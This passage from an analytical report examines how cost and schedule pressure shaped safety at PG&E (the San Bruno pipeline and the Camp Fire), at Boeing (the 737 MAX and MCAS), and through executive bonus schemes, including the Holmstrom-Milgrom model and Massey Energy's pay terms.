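The best evidence on how PG&E spent its maintenance money comes from its gas business. On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline and transport accidents, concluded that two failures by PG&E probably caused the explosion. The company had installed a badly welded section of pipe in 1956, and its later inspection programme had failed to find it.

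The Commission's safety staff then had the consultancy Overland audit PG&E's spending on gas transmission and storage. Harpster, who had managed the audit, gave the revised results in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012) and compared them with those of PG&E's expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin.

| Measure | Harpster, for the Commission's staff | O'Loughlin, for PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and maintenance spending against the authorised amount, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
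| Capital spending against the authorised amount, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what PG&E needed to earn its authorised return, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |

The two experts agreed that the business had been very profitable. It earned on average about three percentage points more than its authorised return, which was between 10.6% and 11.4%. They disagreed about whether PG&E had withheld money from the pipelines, because the Commission had mostly approved overall settlements without specifying how much was for maintenance or construction. For the years in which this mattered most, Harpster used PG&E's forecasts of its own needs, while O'Loughlin used the revenue PG&E obtained in the settlements. Harpster also left out $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. *Analysis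 of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by the consultancy Brattle of its work for the same case, likewise maintains that PG&E spent at least as much as its rates allowed and that the staff's audit was deficient.

O'Loughlin's method shows whether PG&E spent what customers were paying for, while Harpster's comes closer to showing whether it spent what it had said it needed. Harpster's is more useful for judging safety, because the amount of inspection a pipeline needs does not depend on the outcome of a negotiation. However, the $157 million shortfall is disputed.

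PG&E's internal documents are stronger evidence than either total, and O'Loughlin did not address them because PG&E had not asked him to. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013) sets out many of them. The staff who wrote it were arguing a case against PG&E, but they cited the company's own budgets and reviews:

- PG&E had planned to replace 15 miles of old transmission pipe a year. In 2000 it moved this work into a new programme, which it expected to save $60 million, and over the next 11 years it replaced 25 miles instead of 165.
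- The number of unionised maintenance workers in gas transmission fell from 302 in 1998 to 220 in 2010.
- In 2008 PG&E spent 30% less on checking the condition of its pipes than the gas business had first requested. Its reviewers warned that the effects of deferred maintenance were greatest when it continued for several years, as they expected it to.
- In 2010 managers adopted a plan to put off all project work that no code or contract required until "2011 or beyond".

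One of these cost cuts, on pipe inspection, is directly relevant to the explosion. The most thorough way to check a buried pipe is to send an instrument through it, which can detect cracks as well as thinning metal. PG&E's engineers wrote in 2008 that they strongly preferred this method for the pipes under the most stress, but that it was "not financially viable at current funding rates". The company increasingly used a cheaper method, in which staff identify places where corrosion is likely and dig there. The San Bruno pipe failed at a bad weld, which a search for corrosion is unlikely to find. An internal inspection might have found it, but PG&E might not have inspected that section in time.

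PG&E's spending on gas pipelines did not fall every year. In 2009 unplanned repairs put the company $6.3 million over its pipeline maintenance budget, and it then imposed strict hiring controls to close the gap. BP's Texas City refinery had also spent more on maintenance as its equipment broke down.

While making these cuts, PG&E paid shareholders quarterly dividends and bought back $2.3 billion of stock. The staff argued that PG&E had diverted money from safety budgets to meet shareholders' earnings expectations and to build a reserve for its electricity business. The payouts show that PG&E could have afforded more maintenance, but not that a particular dividend came out of a particular inspection budget, because companies pool their cash.

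Poor management may explain part of PG&E's problems. Overland also audited the company's local gas distribution business, which earned an average return of 12.7% a year from 2003 to 2010, above the authorised 11.3%. KPBS (2013) reported that the auditors could not say exactly how PG&E had spent the money, and that they blamed ineffective executives and weak training, supervision and record-keeping. PG&E's president, Chris Johns, conceded in a statement that its past gas operations "were not what they should have been" (PG&E, 2012).

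In 2015 the Commission penalised PG&E $1.6 billion over San Bruno, including about $850 million for pipeline improvements. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* explains that PG&E had to keep most of that investment out of its rate base, so shareholders would earn nothing on it. The penalty was as large as the company's 2014 earnings, but the Commission's president, Michael Picker, said PG&E was big enough to shrug off financial penalties (Knickmeyer 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*). A federal court convicted the company of several felonies in 2016, and it was on probation when the Camp Fire started.

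The gas audit is only indirect evidence about the broken hook. It covered a different part of the company and ended eight years before the fire. Also, the federal energy regulator, not the California commission, sets what PG&E may charge for high-voltage lines like Caribou-Palermo. The audit shows how PG&E's managers treated maintenance when money was tight, but it did not cover the budget for this line.

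### The charge of "run to failure"

The main evidence about the power lines comes from the criminal case, in which prosecutors accused PG&E of a "run to failure" policy of leaving parts in place until they broke. A transmission line above dry hills can start a fire when it fails, so the policy is dangerous there even though it is sensible for a light bulb. PG&E told a federal judge that it did not maintain the line this way, but Nick Bantz, a former PG&E metallurgist, told ABC10 that staff had talked about run to failure as company policy.

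PG&E's written rules support its denial. Its manual required workers to fix a steel part within 12 months once it was 30% worn, and immediately once it was 50% worn. But PG&E had stopped sending people up the towers to check for wear, so the result on the Caribou-Palermo line was much the same as if the company had decided to let the hooks fail.

An incident seven months before the fire suggests how staff dealt with such wear when they found it. Crews discovered badly worn plates on a line east of San Francisco that was about 72 years old. The worst plate was 62% worn, and at the rate of wear calculated by PG&E's own laboratory, it was already more than half worn by 2005. The supervisor responsible had the plates replaced and sent them to the laboratory, as the rules intended. The laboratory then calculated that they had had another 25 to 28 years of "remaining life". Its report acknowledged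 that the metal could crack, as the hook on tower 27/222 did, but the calculation assumed that it would only wear through steadily.

Bantz called the figure "bogus" and said the laboratory's engineers were under pressure to provide the numbers managers wanted because the laboratory depended on other departments for paid work. This is one former employee's opinion, and PG&E did not tell ABC10 why it wanted the calculation. The report did recommend more inspections elsewhere. Six days after the laboratory finished, PG&E issued the order to climb the Caribou-Palermo towers, but the company would not say whether the two were connected.

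Prosecutors also linked the inspections to money. They said PG&E had cut inspection budgets and required fewer inspections. They also said it had ranked supervisors by whether they stayed within their monthly inspection budgets, and that this affected their bonuses. PG&E admitted to the judge that it had ranked supervisors and tied their bonuses to costs in this way, and said it had stopped both practices.

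This evidence makes it likely that financial pressure reduced PG&E's chance of finding the worn hook, but it is less direct than the evidence on BP's blowdown drum at Texas City, where a manager chose a smaller flare line and recorded the saving as a reason. No comparable document has emerged in which a PG&E manager rejected a climbing inspection of tower 27/222 because of the cost. Financial pressure also does not fully explain the missing records. Because PG&E did not know how old its hooks were, it might have spent a larger budget on something else.

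### Penalties and bankruptcy

The regulator's staff found 12 safety violations connected with the Camp Fire, according to Audacy's *State Finds Dozen Of Safety Violations By PG&E Before Camp Fire*. In December 2019, PG&E signed a settlement with the staff covering this fire and a series of fires in 2017. It agreed not to charge customers for $1.625 billion of wildfire-related costs and to spend another $50 million of shareholders' money on safety measures. PG&E disputed some of the alleged violations and did not contest others, which the settlement did not treat as an admission. The agreement still needed approval from the full Commission and the bankruptcy court.

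PG&E pleaded guilty on 16 June 2020. It paid the maximum criminal fine, $3.5 million, and another $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they did not have the evidence. PG&E maintained that it valued public safety above all else. It has since pointed to more frequent inspections in areas of high fire danger, and to the heat, drought and wind that have made fires more likely across its territory. William Alsup, the federal judge supervising its probation, told its lawyers not to blame climate change, because the company had known about that risk for decades.

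PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, more than two months after the Camp Fire. CBS News reported that the company estimated its liabilities from that fire and those of 2017 could exceed $30 billion. The bankruptcy resulted from the fires, so it cannot have caused the earlier neglect. PG&E was under pressure from budgets and earnings targets when it cancelled work on the line and cut back its inspections.

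The 2017 fires also show that more maintenance would not have prevented every loss. Most of the fires covered by the settlement started when trees or branches fell on power lines. Tree experts working for the investigators found visible decay or other defects in several of the trees and thought PG&E should have removed or pruned them, but they judged other trees sound.

The bankruptcy also limited what victims could recover, much as in Shavell's example of a utility that could do more damage than it could pay for. PG&E survived, but it paid fire victims partly in its own shares, through a trust that would sell them. Phil Binstock, whose 87-year-old father died in the fire, received a first payment of $25,000 before lawyers' fees in early 2021. The size of any further payment depended on PG&E's stock price, which another fire could lower.

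## Boeing: cost and schedule pressure in the 737 MAX programme

BP and PG&E let old equipment decay, but at Boeing financial pressure affected the design, testing and pilot training for a new aircraft, the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The main public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft as safe to fly.

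### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an update of its A320 airliner with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He saw no compelling business case and preferred to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

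American Airlines changed the Boeing chief executive's mind about re-engining the 737. The airline had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive reportedly phoned his Boeing counterpart to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the new model the following month.

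An industry analyst estimated at the time that a completely new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. A new design would also take longer, and Boeing's executives feared losing customers to Airbus in the meantime. Boeing chose to re-engine the 737, and the decision was a commercial success. By March 2017, when the FAA certified the first 737 MAX, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the aircraft. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each one it delivered.

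Updating the 737 created a handling problem, and Boeing's promise to airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the new aircraft with little extra training limited how it could solve that problem. Updating an old design is not unsafe in itself, and a new one might have had serious faults too. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a newer design, in 2013 after two battery fires, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA there too.

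### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can cause a stall, a loss of lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

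MCAS relied on a measurement of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly.

Several people at Boeing noticed parts of this danger. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

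In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Engineers did not repeat their analysis of possible failures after this change. After a test flight in June, one employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but said that a pilot who fought MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. The pilots in both crashes later faced this problem.

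Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He told the Committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. His account suggests that knowledge of the danger was scattered across the company, and that nobody who approved the system consciously traded safety for money. None of the emails and minutes described here gives cost as a reason for using one sensor. The evidence about money mostly concerns the training and warnings that might have helped pilots once the sensor failed.

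### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser problem or how the crew had dealt with it.

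The same aircraft took off again the next morning with a different crew, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery work.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

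### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

The FAA sets five levels of training, from A to E, for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly. Pilots can complete Level B on a computer, so the airline doesn't have to pay for simulator sessions. Teal told the Committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the 737 MAX. Engineers therefore had to consider both whether a new cockpit feature would make the aircraft safer and whether it would require more training.

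Boeing also had a contractual reason to avoid simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to reduce the price of each 737 MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft. The discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and about $391 million if Southwest used every option. By Moody's estimate, $1 million was about 7% to 8% of Boeing's profit on each aircraft.

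Boeing recognised early that MCAS might prevent it from getting Level B. In June 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes of their meeting, stressing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and another company record mentioned cost. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

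In March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The same day, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew nothing about the redesign. The Committee found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. When foreign airlines later asked about simulator sessions, Boeing's chief technical pilot argued against them and persuaded at least one airline to do without them. He wrote to a colleague in December 2017, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

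These records are the clearest evidence in the case linking money to what pilots knew about the aircraft. Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes, since it would have helped only if the exercises included a false activation of MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines owned a 737 MAX simulator, but the captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on it. Boeing had described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018, so the airline had some information about it before the second crash.

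Boeing continued to resist extra training after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019 it told the FAA that leaving MCAS out of the training manual was still justified. It recommended Level A training, in which pilots only read printed material. A year later, with the fleet grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots.

### Warning systems that Boeing left out

Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly included a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the 737 MAX has no such system. The FAA certified the MAX as an amended version of an existing aircraft, which allowed Boeing to request exceptions to newer rules that it could show were impractical to follow.

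In June 2012 a Boeing employee warned colleagues in a presentation that full compliance with the rule on cockpit alerts would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. The employee proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and wanted the finance staff's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted Boeing's argument.

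This resembles BP's decision to build a smaller flare line at Texas City. In both cases, a dated document gives cost as a reason for leaving out equipment that was relevant to the later accident. The Lion Air crew faced a confusing mass of warnings, and pilot confusion contributed to both MAX crashes. Some experts believe the missing system might have reduced that confusion. But it would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, so the link to the deaths is weaker than with BP's missing flare.

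Boeing managers also rejected an engineer's 2013 suggestion to give the 737 MAX a synthetic airspeed system, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer as a check on its speed sensors. The 787 already had one, but the managers objected to the cost and feared that the system might lead the FAA to require simulator training. It could have prevented the crashes only if Boeing had also used it to check the angle-of-attack readings that MCAS relied on, so the refusal is good evidence of Boeing's priorities but weaker evidence of what caused the crashes.

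In 2012 engineers had also considered a light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed, but they dropped the idea and included MCAS failures in an existing alert for the Speed Trim system. The light, which critics often mention, would have shown that MCAS had not activated when it should. In both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it was doing to the aircraft, which was more than Boeing's early plans for the light included.

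### The schedule and the Renton factory

Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said it counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. He said the clock reminded staff of the schedule, but that managers also wanted them to be thorough. The clock is evidence that staff felt production pressure, but not that anybody skipped a test because of it.

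In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours of regression testing on the 737 MAX's electronics. Regression tests check that a change to one part of a system has not damaged another. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Nobody has shown that the lost hours would have exposed the flaw in MCAS, and several employees partly recognised the flaw anyway.

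Boeing assembles the 737 MAX at Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there and a former naval officer, emailed the factory's general manager, Scott Campbell, to warn that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. Pierson wrote that he was now hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would pause production over such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production and rehired retired workers to keep the factory going. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about three months after the meeting.

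Pierson's warning deserved a better response, but it was about how workers were assembling the aircraft, and MCAS was a design problem. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement part that a Florida repair company had rebuilt. A slower production line would not have changed MCAS or improved that sensor, so this episode explains less about the crashes than its timing suggests.

### Returns to shareholders

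Boeing had plenty of money while it was developing the 737 MAX. The Committee cites research published in May 2019 by the economist William Lazonick, who counted $17.4 billion in dividends and $43.1 billion in share buybacks from 2013 to the first months of 2019. When a company buys back its own shares, the remaining shares usually rise in value.

Together the payments came to $60.5 billion, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft and more than 150 times the $391 million that Boeing risked owing Southwest. Boeing could have afforded more testing, better alerts and simulator training. It was under pressure to sell aircraft quickly and return money to shareholders, but it was in no danger of running out of cash.

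Lazonick argued that these payments may help explain why Boeing did not spend enough on testing and safety analysis for the 737 MAX. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the totals. As the Committee describes them, the documents behind the decisions on training, alerts and airspeed refer to programme costs, the schedule and customers' needs, but not to dividends or buybacks. Boeing also chose to update the 737 in 2011, before the period his totals cover.

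Critics often trace Boeing's interest in its share price to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had intended to make Boeing run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the Committee that finance gradually came to matter more than engineering. Their accounts suggest why managers were so careful about costs, but they do not show why any particular part of the 737 MAX was designed as it was.

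Boeing did reward one individual, Teal, for keeping the programme on time, giving him restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016. He approved the redesign of MCAS that March but said he did not know then about its most dangerous features. Nothing suggests that the stock influenced him.

### Delegated certification

For more than 50 years, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for part of its approval work, an arrangement known as delegated certification. It does this because it has limited staff and because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than anyone else. Regulators in other countries do the same. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked whether designs met federal rules. They were supposed to represent the FAA in this work, although they worked for Boeing.

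The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep control of anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (about a third) on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks (87%).

In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Committee found several occasions when representatives knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA:

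- At least four knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS.
- One agreed in 2013 to avoid describing MCAS as a new function.
- One raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on.
- One accepted a three-year delay in repairing an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

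The angle-of-attack disagree alert was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, leaving it inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing publicly blamed its software supplier, although it had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the error.

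Boeing could legally withhold much of this information. It told the Committee that it had no duty to share the internal documents recording the ten-second test. The FAA did not require a sensor alert for safety, but once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to make it work.

The FAA's offices communicated poorly with one another, and its staff did not ask Boeing enough questions. The agency first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, and its draft report found no breach of FAA regulations. The Committee concluded that if an aircraft could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. Congress tightened some of them in December 2020.

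### Wrong assumptions about pilots

The House Committee listed production pressure first among the five themes of its investigation. One party's staff wrote the committee's report and stated their conclusions strongly, but they relied mostly on Boeing's own records and interviews with its managers. Other official reviews give more weight to engineering and regulation.

In September 2019 the NTSB stressed that simultaneous alerts increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. It was concerned that manufacturers did not have to use validated methods to study how pilots respond to failures. The following month, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had followed its process for certifying modified aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address the combined effects of many changes or how pilots would react to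 them. Engineers can make such mistakes at a company under no financial pressure.

An advisory committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation was less critical of the certification system in its January 2020 report. It asked a range of experts whether certifying the 737 MAX as a new type would have brought closer scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the 737 MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate, because a new type would have had to meet modern rules on alerts. The engineer was probably right about the alerts, but certification as a new type would not have corrected Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation in time. The committee also wanted the FAA to pay more attention to how several changes together affect a crew.

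Some critics blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the crew who had flown the aircraft before flight 610 had not recorded information that could have saved it. But both pilots on flight 610 had thousands of hours of experience on 737s, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a damaged airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that manufacturers should not build aircraft with flaws that pilots must overcome.

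Boeing had a financial reason not to question its wrong assumption that pilots would counter MCAS within seconds. If they could be relied on to do so, they hardly needed simulator training or a description of the system, and Boeing could keep its promise to airlines. Boeing's failure to question the assumption may have been partly an honest mistake of the kind Vaughan found at NASA, since engineers repeated the ten-second result in at least six internal documents and did not try to hide it from colleagues. But the technical pilots deliberately tried to prevent simulator training, and they saw the savings as an achievement.

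Without the race against Airbus and the promise to Southwest, Boeing might still have connected MCAS to one sensor and misjudged how pilots would react, but it would have had much less reason to leave MCAS out of the manual or oppose simulator training. Financial pressure therefore explains pilots' poor preparation for an MCAS fault better than it explains the fault itself.

### How the criminal case ended

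In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not cover Boeing's budgets or schedule. Boeing admitted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets set conditions. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

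Later that year, according to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Reed O'Connor held that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the relatives of people killed in both crashes. This gave them legal rights as victims of a crime. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes, in a single sentence, to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. Neither court held a trial on what caused the crashes.

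In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. In May 2025 the Department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would in return pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety improvements. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The Department argued that a jury might spare Boeing further punishment if the case went to trial.

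O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He believed he had no authority to refuse, but he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reported. The appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, so the case ended without a conviction. By September 2026, a $444.5 million fund was about to start paying the estates of the 346 people who died, an average of about $1.3 million each (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

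## Executive pay that rewarded cost cutting

At BP and PG&E, some of the managers who decided what to inspect and repair could earn a bigger bonus by spending less. Bonuses give managers a personal stake in the company's financial goals, so they are a likely way for financial pressure to affect safety work. How much harm they do depends largely on what the company can measure.

### Why paying for one task can harm another

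*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A factory worker, for example, may have to produce goods and look after the machine that makes them. If the employer pays for each item produced, the worker has a reason to run the machine hard and neglect its upkeep. A bonus therefore affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

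Suppose the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. Let *B₁* and *B₂* be the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task, and let *k* be the effort that each extra unit on the first task draws away from the second. (In the model, *k* is how much work on the first task adds to the burden of the second, divided by how quickly the second becomes burdensome by itself.) The best bonus rate for the first task is then:

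bonus rate = *B₁* − *k* × *B₂*

If the measured task were the only one, the employer should pay its full value, *B₁*. But if the measured task is worth 10, the unmeasured one is worth 30 and *k* is one half, the formula gives 10 − 15 = −5. A negative rate for the measured task would mean paying people to do less of it, so the employer does best to offer no bonus, even though it can measure that task perfectly.

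Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to an employee who uses the firm's equipment. The firm needs both output and upkeep but cannot measure upkeep. If the employee finds both equally tiring, any bonus for output, however small, leads to no upkeep, and the firm should pay a fixed wage. Strong rewards for output do less harm when the worker owns the equipment and bears the loss as it wears out. Fast-food chains seemed to fit this pattern. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus linked to sales or profit.

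A refinery manager who expects to move on in three years is much more like the employee than the owner. But the model's extreme result depends on assuming that people willingly do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks, and on leaving out a manager's fear of killing someone or going to prison. The model can be used to find the best contract, but not to measure how much a particular bonus changed anyone's behaviour.

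### A bonus formula that rewards postponed maintenance

In an invented example, a refinery manager has a target bonus of $200,000, of which 50% depends on costs, 40% on output and 10% on the recordable injury rate. The cost part pays an extra 10% for every 1% the manager saves from a $100 million budget.

The manager postpones $5 million of pipe inspections and meets the other targets exactly. The cost part of the bonus now pays $150,000 instead of $100,000, which raises the whole bonus to $250,000. The injury rate stays the same because a thinning pipe doesn't injure anyone until it bursts.

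Giving injuries more weight does not remove the incentive to postpone the inspections. If costs and injuries each counted for 30%, postponing them would still add $30,000 to the bonus. The gain is smaller only because costs count for less, since the injury score is the same whether or not the inspections take place.

The prospect of losing the bonus after an accident is also a weak deterrent. If the delay raised the yearly risk of a major accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, and an accident would cost the manager the full $250,000, the manager's expected loss would rise by 0.004 × $250,000, or $1,000 a year.

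### BP's 10% for safety

Merritt testified to Congress that safety counted for only 10% in the pay plans of BP's refining and marketing business, and was measured only by the recordable injury rate. The plans gave most weight to financial results and to what BP called "cost leadership". BP managers raised the Texas City site's bonuses even though three workers had died there in 2004.

At Prudhoe Bay, BP's consultants found that senior managers' incentives were based on cost and production. Bonuses and budget targets therefore both pushed managers to cut costs, which makes it hard to separate their effects. At least two BP managers resisted the cuts despite these incentives.

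### Massey Energy before the Upper Big Branch explosion

Massey Energy, an American coal company, published its executive pay terms in much more detail. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. MSHA, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, found that worn bits on a coal-cutting machine had probably ignited methane. Coal dust that Massey had allowed to build up then turned a small explosion into a huge one. The agency concluded that Massey had promoted a culture that "valued production over safety".

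An independent panel appointed by the state's governor came to a similar conclusion, according to KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture* (2011). Claims Journal reported that Massey consistently maintained that gas had escaped through a crack in the mine floor. MSHA agreed that methane had probably come from the floor, but said the amount was small and that proper ventilation and dust control would have prevented a disaster.

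Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement*, sent to shareholders in 2010, sets out how the company calculated the 2009 performance pay of its chief executive, Don Blankenship. He received an annual cash bonus and much larger awards of units whose value depended on the share price.

| Measure | Weight in cash bonus | Weight in unit awards |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest and tax | 15% | 50% |
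| Tons of coal | 15% | 10% |
| Mining productivity | 10% | 30% |
| Fulfilment of contracts | 15% | none |
| Lost-time injury rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reduction in environmental violations | 10% | none |
| Succession planning, staff retention and diversity | 25% | none |
| **Amount earned for 2009** | **$1,278,000** | **$9.7 million** |

Blankenship's total pay for the year was $17.8 million, $6.8 million more than in 2008, WVIA (2010) reported.

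In the year before its mine exploded, Massey's cash bonus plan rewarded its chief executive, Blankenship, for better safety but paid him nothing for production. The company sold 36.7 million tons, below the 41 million minimum for a production payment, and its earnings only just passed the minimum for that part of the bonus. The lost-time injury rate fell by 13.9%, and a fall of 2% was enough for the maximum payment. On the scale in the proxy statement, this would have earned Blankenship $225,000, compared with $90,000 for meeting the target.

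The injury rate was a poor measure of the danger of an explosion. *Fatality and Injury Summary*, a table of the mine's record, lists 14 lost-time injuries among Massey's own employees there in 2009, a rate of 5.81 per 200,000 hours worked. The rate was 2.41 in 2007, when there were five such injuries, and 6.07 in 2008. The table counts deaths separately, so the explosion, which killed 29 people, need not have raised this rate. Massey Energy later told shareholders that federal inspectors had commented favourably on the mine shortly before the explosion, and that the mine had no lost-time accidents from 1 January to 4 April, the day before it exploded. If so, its rate on the bonus measure was zero for that period.

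The figures may also have been wrong. MSHA's audit found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as its operator had reported. This shows how unreliable a measure can be when the company that bases pay on it also counts the accidents. It does not prove that Massey paid Blankenship on the basis of false figures, because the audit covered one mine and the bonus depended on a company-wide rate.

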